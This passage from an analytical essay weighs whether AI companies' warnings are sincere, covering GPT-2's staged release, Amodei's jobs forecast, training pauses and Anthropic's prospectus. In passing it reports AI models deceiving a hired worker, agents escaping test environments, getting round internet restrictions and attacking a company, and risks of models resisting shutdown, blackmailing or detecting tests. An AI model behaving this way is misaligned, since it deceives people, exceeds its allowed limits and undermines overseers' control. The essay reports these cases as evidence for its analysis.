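People who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said about AI. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models, and a slowdown would reduce its orders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. His company has since announced $65 million for two political committees active in state elections, according to the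 Los Angeles Times. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg among the proponents of the distraction argument. He was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that AI's current problems deserve full attention.

None of this refutes Huang, Zuckerberg or Clegg, just as profiting from a warning does not make it false. A motive makes a person more likely to say something whether or not it is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts with nothing to gain would warn the public 60 per cent of the time if a danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning would then be six times as likely if the danger were real. Now suppose that these experts stand to profit from alarm, and that this leads half of those who would have kept quiet to speak up. The figures become 80 per cent and 55 per cent, and the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5. A listener who began at even odds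 would be 86 per cent confident that the danger was real after the first kind of warning, but only 59 per cent confident after the second.

If profit led everyone to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning would not be evidence either way. It would count as evidence against the danger only if experts warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. A sceptic could argue that they do, because tobacco companies denied a real danger, so perhaps only a company with a harmless product can risk boasting that it is deadly. By the same reasoning, the calm of Nvidia and Meta would be a reason for alarm, which sceptics do not usually accept.

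## Earlier warnings and what followed, 2019 to 2025

Even when people can't tell what motivates someone to warn about AI, they can check that person's record. Some of those who warn about AI today were already doing so in 2015, and a few of their later warnings were specific enough that events could prove them wrong.

### Before there was a product

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and he thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. OpenAI did not exist yet, so Altman had no model to advertise and no market position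 for regulation to protect.

Altman raised the subject privately that May in an email to Elon Musk, which became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked. He added that the project would support all regulation.

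Even a private email can be a pitch. Musk was rich and had said the previous autumn that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, so anyone who wanted his money had good reason to agree with him. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to his co-founders that the organization should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". The founders were therefore willing to choose a public message for its effect on recruitment, although this message was about openness, not danger.

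An exchange from September 2017 is better evidence of belief. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, to object to a corporate structure that could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship. Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding them until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. People who talked about the danger only to please a donor would hardly have used that argument against him. But they were also fighting over who would run a potentially very valuable company, and in a private journal from that year, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.

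These documents make it hard to argue that the talk of danger began as a way to sell chatbots. They don't show whether fear still guides what the founders do, since a person can fear a technology and also want to get rich from it. They also give little evidence about whether the fear is justified. Amodei was reading Altman's drafts on the subject before either had a company in this field, so they may not have independently reached the view they share today.

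### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI first acted publicly on such a fear with GPT-2, a program trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. The company announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Because of "concerns about malicious applications", it withheld the full model and released a version about 8 per cent of the size. OpenAI listed four possible misuses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

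The announcement contained several hedges and ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also described the model's weaknesses, such as writing about fires burning under water, and estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics.

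Many researchers were unimpressed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that critics called the claims overblown or disingenuous and suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan also notes that OpenAI had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration. The digital-rights group EFF did not say whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model but admitted he did not know whether OpenAI should have done so.

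In May OpenAI released a model with 345 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. It called this "staged release" and gave the larger models to selected partners for study. MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. OpenAI later referred to its "original staged release plan", but in its February announcement it had promised only further discussion in six months.

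OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters in August. By then, it had heard from more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back large models of their own. Those groups gained little from OpenAI's publicity, so their caution suggests that at least some informed outsiders found the worry reasonable. It might also mean that OpenAI had made releasing a large model look irresponsible.

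OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November and reported what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the version already available. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. After nine months, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it warned that it could not be aware of every threat.

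People could have misused GPT-2, but there was little sign that they did. In a March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" compared with what the model could do. It now prefers to release systems early and learn from how people use them.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputes this. He wrote on X that nobody had based the decision on a theory of sudden leaps, that the gradual release was an early case of the approach OpenAI now favours, and that many security experts had thanked the company. He also suspected that the post was shifting the burden of proof, so that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify withholding a model. Each side has an interest in its own account. Brundage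 was defending his own work, and by 2025 OpenAI had products to ship and a reason to treat its past caution as an early mistake.

The text-generation problems did arrive with later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its systems, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, looked back on the episode in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage in which he compares himself to an investor who has the right idea about the future but little chance of timing the market. By then, Willison notes, anyone could train a model like GPT-2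 for about $20.

### Three documents from 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report that included a long section on risks, much of it about faults in the product. The company warned that GPT-4 made things up, and that this could become more dangerous as the model improved, because users would check it less. Courts have since penalized many lawyers for citing cases that chatbots invented. A New York judge imposed one of the first of these fines, $5,000, in June 2023.

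The report was often reassuring about more dramatic dangers. OpenAI found GPT-4 useful for drafting phishing emails but no better than existing tools at finding new security flaws. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested an early version and found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help. Journalists paid more attention to an anecdote from those tests, in which the model told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. OpenAI would probably have written a different report if its main aim had been to frighten people.

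OpenAI also warned that it might push competitors into a race that would speed up AI and lower safety standards. It gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety work before the launch. The forecasters it consulted thought that delaying another six months would reduce the danger. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the race followed, though people still dispute whether safety standards fell.

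Two weeks after the launch, the Future of Life Institute published the letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They said the laboratories were already in an out-of-control race, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. They gave no probability or date for that loss. No leading laboratory paused. The six months ended in September without a catastrophe, but the signatories had not predicted one within that time.

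The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the letter, though people often cite it as an example of the industry frightening the public. Altman complained that it lacked technical nuance. Musk signed it in the same month that he registered a new AI company in Nevada, and a pause by the leading companies would have helped him catch up. That motive is much less plausible for signatories such as Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher.

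The three heads did sign the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence recommends making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority to reduce, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about much else could sign it. But it does not forecast an event, and it gives no probability, mechanism or timeframe, so nobody can check it against what happened later, including the critics who responded that year with charges of regulatory capture.

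### Half of all entry-level office jobs

Amodei was much more specific in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years. That range runs from May 2026, which has passed, to May 2030. His main hedge was the word "could". He also described one very possible scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows rapidly and 20 per cent of people are out of work. When critics said he was hyping his product, he suggested they ask themselves what would happen if the warning were right, which is a sensible question but doesn't provide evidence for the warning.

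American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people over 25 with a university degree, it was 2.4 per cent. Reaching even the bottom of Amodei's range would take about ten million more unemployed people. The drop makes the job market look slightly better than it was, because the share of adults working or looking for work also fell, from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent. Even so, these figures don't resemble a collapse, and the economist Luis Garicano writes in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that if the job apocalypse is coming, there are no signs of it yet.

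A national average could hide trouble among beginners, who are a small part of the workforce and the subject of half of Amodei's forecast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. The gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

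Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations is a less likely explanation. The finding fits the direction of Amodei's warning, but 19 per cent is far below the half he warned of. The figure also measures a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of jobs that employers eliminated.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, publicly disagreed with the forecast. He wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). In his data, unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's model. He did see weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, which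 is compatible with the payroll study. Weaker hiring may not show up as unemployment, because graduates who are not hired may return to university or take other work.

McCrory's essay is some evidence that Amodei speaks for himself, because it would be strange for Anthropic to let its chief economist contradict a coordinated sales message based on fear of job losses. The essay is also evidence against Amodei's numbers.

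Amodei has also changed his forecast of how AI will affect jobs. In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. By May he was suggesting that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will expand the remaining 10 per cent and become far more productive. In June he was more pessimistic again, saying that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. An honest person can change his mind as evidence comes in, but these shifts make it harder to say which forecast he should be held accountable for.

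The lack of a jump in unemployment so far is only mild evidence against the original forecast. For illustration, if the jump was equally likely to come in any month between May 2026 and May 2030, even a correct forecast had a seven-in-eight chance of no jump by November 2026, when six of the 48 months had passed. The figures are stronger evidence against a gradual rise, because some of it should already be visible.

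### Sorting the warnings

Several of these documents contain more than one warning, and the parts have fared differently.

| Warning | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam (2019) | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | Failed, if it was a forecast |
| Language models will make fake content cheaper (2019) | Influence operations and content farms adopted later models | Fulfilled |
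| Users will trust GPT-4's convincing errors (2023) | Lawyers filed invented cases in court | Fulfilled |
| A race will speed up AI and lower safety standards (2023) | The race happened; the effect on standards is disputed | Partly fulfilled |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent (2025) | Unemployment at 4.0 per cent; a 19 per cent gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Not due until May 2030 |
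| AI could cause loss of control or extinction (2015, 2023) | No date or intermediate step to check | Too vague to judge |

The warnings that came true were about ordinary misuse and error, and most were easy to make. Altman's 2023 remark, quoted by Garicano, that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" would be even easier to fulfil, since some jobs disappear every year. Being right about such claims does little to make a speaker's warnings about extinction more credible.

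### Crying wolf

Sceptics argue that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and little happened, so the public should not be alarmed when a company withholds a later model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The villagers in Aesop's fable reason the same way when they ignore the shepherd boy after many false alarms, though this time a wolf has come. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark also put their names to the GPT-2 announcement.

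The inference is basically sound, because a single false alarm can greatly reduce the value of a speaker's later warnings as evidence. In an invented example, two kinds of speaker both warn about 90 per cent of real dangers, but the careful kind also warns about 10 per cent of harmless things and the jumpy kind about 80 per cent. A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either kind should treat a first warning as twice as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. After one clear false alarm, the chance that the speaker is careful falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent, and the next warning is only 1.25 times as probable if the danger is real.

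The GPT-2 case is a poor example of a false alarm, though, because OpenAI was taking a precaution against misuse it considered possible, not predicting that the misuse would happen. Suppose serious misuse would do 20 times as much harm as a nine-month delay, and the delay would prevent it. The delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse is above 5 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the delay is justified even though no misuse would have happened nine times out of ten anyway, so the absence of misuse does not show that the delay was a mistake.

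Critics can still argue that OpenAI misjudged the odds, or that the delay achieved little because other groups soon built the same thing. Those objections are better than pointing out that no disaster followed. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who conclude only that OpenAI looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, will respond too late to a real danger.

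The inference also applies a lesson from a weak model to a much stronger one. GPT-2 could write about a page of coherent text before it went off topic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could plan and carry out an attack on a real company. The fact that people found little criminal use for GPT-2 is almost no evidence of what those agents can do. It is somewhat more informative about the judgement of those who were worried in 2019, and a reader may reasonably trust Amodei and Clark a little less because of it.

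This defence can be abused. If every failed warning is excused because the model turned out to be too weak, and the next model is always stronger, then no number of failures will ever count. Sceptics are right to object to that, especially when the warnings are about extinction. A warning with no date and no observable consequence can never count against its author, who can always say the time has not yet come. Someone could have repeated Altman's 2015 sentence every year since then without being proved wrong. That person may be right, but such a clean record is no reason to trust them.

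Amodei's job forecast is better in this respect because it has numbers and a deadline, but it lacks a probability. If unemployment is still near 4 per cent in May 2030, he can truthfully reply that he only said it could rise. If he had put the chance of a rise at 60 per cent and an economist had put it at 5 per cent, he would have given the lack of a rise a 40 per cent chance and the economist would have given it 95 per cent. Listeners would then know how much less to trust him.

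## What the companies gave up and what they did not

A forecast about AI can go untested for years, but the companies decide every few weeks whether to train, release or hold back a model. These decisions are better evidence of what their leaders believe than speeches are, but only if leaders who didn't believe their own warnings would have decided differently. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld models and paused training, but both also kept building stronger models.

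### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, and restricted access to it instead of selling it to everyone. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that this was an expensive decision. Anthropic's annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) had just risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, and he thought Mythos would probably push it into the hundreds of billions. Sceptics replied that he gave no source for that estimate, that the model may not have been ready, and that praising a product the public couldn't buy was a good way to excite investors before a share sale.

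A rough check against Anthropic's later results suggests that Wiblin's estimate was several times too high. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. That was 47 per cent above the second quarter, when Anthropic announced Mythos, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion. Wiblin was right that new models matter, since Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue. If a general release of Mythos would have added between a tenth and a half to second-quarter revenue, Anthropic gave up between $1.2 billion and $5.8 billion in sales, compared with an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. The company's owners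 bore the loss, along with customers who had harmless uses for the model.

Even this range assumes that Anthropic had enough chips to run Mythos for everyone, which is doubtful. Its revenue had more than tripled in a quarter, and it was hurrying to rent more computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement with Amazon in April and several with SpaceXAI from May onwards. If every chip was already in use, Mythos would have displaced sales of older models, and Anthropic lost only the difference between what the two would have earned. Any fees from the partners with access reduce the loss further. This evidence of a shortage is circumstantial, though, and a company short of chips can raise its prices or start a waiting list without saying publicly that its product is dangerous.

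The sceptics' point about the share sale has some support. Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm to prepare for an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) four months before it announced Mythos (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). But almost anything Anthropic announced in 2026 would have fallen between the law firm's hiring and the sale, so the timing would look the same if the motive was safety. Anthropic also took a risk if it boasted about a model that wasn't ready, because disappointed investors could sue. One defender says Anthropic publishes long, critical documents about its own products and admits mistakes in them that outsiders would struggle to find, which is an unusual way to advertise. However, Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so a reputation for caution has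 commercial value too.

In the earlier illustration, a sacrifice had a likelihood ratio of 10. If publicity, scarce chips and a coming share sale would lead 15 per cent of opportunists, instead of 3 per cent, to withhold a model like Mythos, the ratio falls to 2. A listener who starts at even odds would then be 67 per cent confident that the company is sincere, instead of 91 per cent.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

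OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped much more in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

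The August pauses probably cost the companies little money. If OpenAI depends on new models as heavily as Anthropic does, a two-week pause takes up about a thirteenth of the six months in which a model earns most of its money. The pause only delays that income unless a rival gets ahead in the meantime.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because a rival was ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available at the time. He also anticipated a version 6.2 of Astra, so OpenAI may have lost a few months of sales rather than the whole product. OpenAI's owners bore that loss. Any damage to the business is hard to see so far. Caroline Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports that annualized revenue rose 70 per cent in the third quarter, but that quarter ended before the planned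 release date.

An opportunist would have had good reasons to pause too. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, agents from leading laboratories had repeatedly broken out of test environments since July. A company whose agents attack outsiders can expect lawsuits and investigations whatever its leaders think about extinction, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose 90 per cent of believers and 60 per cent of opportunists would pause after such incidents. Believers would then be 1.5 times as likely to pause, a slightly lower ratio than the illustration gave for a bare warning. The pauses are much better evidence that both companies took the faults in their present systems seriously than that their leaders believed the warnings about extinction.

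### A lost customer and a postponed listing

Anthropic's loss in its dispute with the Pentagon was more visible. The newsletter essay *AI, at a Crossroads* recounts that Amodei refused, after months of negotiation, to give the Defense Department unlimited rights to use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned Pentagon contractors from using Claude. Anthropic could not have staged this loss, since the government chose the penalty, and a company that cared only about money would probably have signed. The refusal may also have pleased employees and private customers. It shows that Anthropic will lose business over a stated principle, but it is weak evidence about whether Amodei expects people to lose control of AI, because the principle concerned what soldiers and police might do with Claude.

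Sam Altman gave up, at most, a chance to list OpenAI's shares a few months early when he ruled out a listing in 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in a September article on a Politico poll, reported that he did so because of safety questions. But according to ПРАЙМ (2026), a Russian news agency, CNBC had already reported in August that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing. Yeni Şafak gives another reason for the delay, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received its rivals. When Greg Brockman discussed the listing in November, he spoke of waiting for the right time and of his confidence in the business. An opportunist with the same timetable could have said what Altman said, so his statement is very weak evidence of sincerity.

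### Spending and the dropped pledge

The companies' spending suggests that their warnings are less sincere. Under the contracts that Hindustan Times describes, Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. It signed or amended the SpaceXAI agreements between May and October 2026, while it was asking the world to consider slowing down. Estimates of the total differ because some include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion in firm commitments to rent chips and servers, while The Tech Portal gives $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases. Of that larger sum, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

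Someone who fears AI may still buy chips to keep up with less careful rivals, so the amount spent is weak evidence of what they believe. The terms of the contracts are harder to reconcile with that fear. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that its income depends on how much customers use its models, so slow growth could leave it unable to meet its debts. A company that expected to stop for a year or two would want contracts it could suspend, but Anthropic may not have been able to get them because competition for chips was fierce. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so the contracts make a pause expensive but still possible.

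Anthropic's division of its computing power is a better test, because the company can change it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic says that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes Amodei's claim that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he believes that, doubling the share to 12 per cent seems a small sacrifice for the benefit. One week is a small sample, and safety research may need good ideas and skilled people more than chips. Still, 6 per cent is low for a company that describes this danger as its reason for existing.

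Anthropic also withdrew a promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it was worth around $4 billion according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. In February 2026, when it was worth at least seventy times as much, Anthropic replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

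The promise was easy to make in 2023, when keeping it would have required little sacrifice. It was evidence of sincerity because Anthropic might later have to make a large sacrifice to keep it or break it publicly. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic avoided the sacrifice and accepted some embarrassment. Its leaders may sincerely have concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing, and changing the policy openly was more honest than quietly reinterpreting it. But an opportunistic company would have made the same change, so the original promise has lost most of its value as evidence of sincerity.

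Amodei made a similar promise on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do. Because Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has broken this promise. What happened to the 2023 pledge is a reason to see how the company acts before giving this one much weight.

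### If we stop, others will not

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed a draft prospectus, and on 4 June it published a case for keeping open the option of a pause in AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, treats the two documents as contradictory because Anthropic assumes in the first that development will continue and asks in the second for the means to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if other leading laboratories, in several countries, stopped on the same terms. Anthropic's reason is that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone.

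A person who sincerely fears AI can hold this position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company stays in the race and 11 per cent if it leaves. An executive who cares only about human survival should stay. But if the company's presence makes all its rivals hurry, and the chance would be 8 per cent without it, the same executive should leave. Nobody can measure these chances, so the executive has to guess them. Staying would make the executive very rich, and even a sincere person can be swayed by that into believing that staying is safer.

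Anthropic is probably right that if it alone stopped, the world would gain little time. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and adds that no leading company has kept its place at the top for long. But the short gap also limits the good that a careful leader can do, because developers with fewer scruples can match its models a few months later.

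A joint pause also carries legal risk. Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down, American authorities might treat the agreement as illegal collusion between competitors. The companies' failure to arrange a pause is therefore only weak evidence that they don't want one. A government could remove this obstacle, so their response to a lawful, enforceable plan would be better evidence of what they want.

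The argument that "others will not stop" excuses a lot, but a company that really believed it would still avoid some kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Would fear of careless rivals justify it? | What the companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models while rivals do the same | Yes | Both do it |
| Opposing a sound law that binds every leading developer | No | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, whose soundness people dispute; both supported SB 315 |
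| Refusing a joint pause that rivals accept and inspectors can verify | No | Untested |
| Giving safety research a small share of resources | Only as far as a larger share would cost the company its place | About 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week |
| Signing contracts that make a later joint pause very expensive | Only if suppliers offer no better terms | Anthropic has signed many |

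A company that offers to stop if everyone else stops gives up nothing while the others refuse. Once they accept, it has to make a large sacrifice, and if it then found new objections, it would show that its offer was insincere. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will host embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work within the company) whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Slowing down is the greater sacrifice, and a company might make it conditional either because it is frightened but in a race or because it is calculating.

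### Statements against interest

A company's statement deserves more trust when it goes against the company's interests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of its research pace. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Potential shareholders would have preferred to hear that its research was already going several times as fast, and so would anyone trying to frighten the public with the speed of AI progress.

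The finding also puts one of Anthropic's figures in perspective. In June the company had reported that its typical engineer shipped roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A reader could easily conclude that research was also going eight times as fast, and someone trying to impress investors or legislators would have left it at that. By publishing the lower figure, Anthropic corrected an impression that might have benefited it.

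The admission may have helped Anthropic, because it came during the September alarm about extinction, when a modest number might calm politicians. "No sustained doubling" is also consistent with a substantial speed-up. The admission is better evidence that Anthropic reports its measurements honestly than that it believes its warnings, but honest reporting is useful to readers who have to rely on the company's other figures.

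### What Anthropic told its investors

Only Anthropic had published a share prospectus by December 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI has submitted a prospectus privately.

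Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, compares this with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which also develops AI. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, that a model that helps build its successor could pass on hard-to-find faults, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic also conceded that it cannot fully assess its models' safety, because they may notice when they are being tested.

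American law treats these statements differently from a speech or a blog post. A company must tell investors about the important risks, and buyers can sue if its registration statement misstates an important fact or leaves out one they needed to know. This generally makes prospectuses more reliable, but a company may pay heavily for omitting a danger and rarely suffers for listing one too many, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

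The sentence about existential risk is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it appears. It says only what "could" happen, no court could show it to be false, and it would help Anthropic defend itself if shareholders sued over a lesser disaster. An opportunistic company with good lawyers would include such a sentence without believing it. The wording isn't standard, however, as Hindustan Times cites a Reuters observation that few companies, if any, had ever suggested in such a document that their product could lead to human extinction.

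Statements about past events are more informative, because a court can check them. For example, Anthropic told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets around the world, a few of them successfully. If Anthropic had invented or inflated that attack, it would now face serious legal risk. This makes the statement closer to the verifiable claims in Grossman's apple-box example than to cheap talk.

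The tone of the prospectus also helps test the theory that warnings of danger are advertising. Newspapers found the warnings extraordinary, but Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought them muted. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two reactions are compatible because the newspapers were comparing the document with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with Anthropic's usual statements, such as Amodei's in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

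Anthropic described AI's dangers more mildly when it asked investors for money than it does in its public warnings. This suggests that it expects plain talk of catastrophe to put investors off rather than attract them, which, by the logic of cheap talk, gives the stronger public warnings somewhat more weight. Its founders did write to prospective shareholders about avoiding AI's dangers, and the Associated Press describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways the company's main selling point, but the founders were offering their competence in handling the danger.

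The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had announced, and they opened at $111.50. This doesn't show that buyers thought the warnings were empty. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, as will every other investment. Even an investor who believed in a 10 per cent chance of extinction would therefore have no reason to value Anthropic's shares less than other investments. Share prices can reflect fear of lawsuits, regulation or a smaller disaster, but not fear of extinction.

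The sale has removed some of Anthropic's possible excuses for not delaying a release. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, together roughly three times the payments due within a year. Its seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote, and a trust without a financial stake elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot force the company to release a model. The founders cannot sell most of their own shares for up to a year, so an expensive delay during that time would reduce their personal fortunes. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test whether the power to stop a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target.

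## Testimony from employees, former employees and outside researchers

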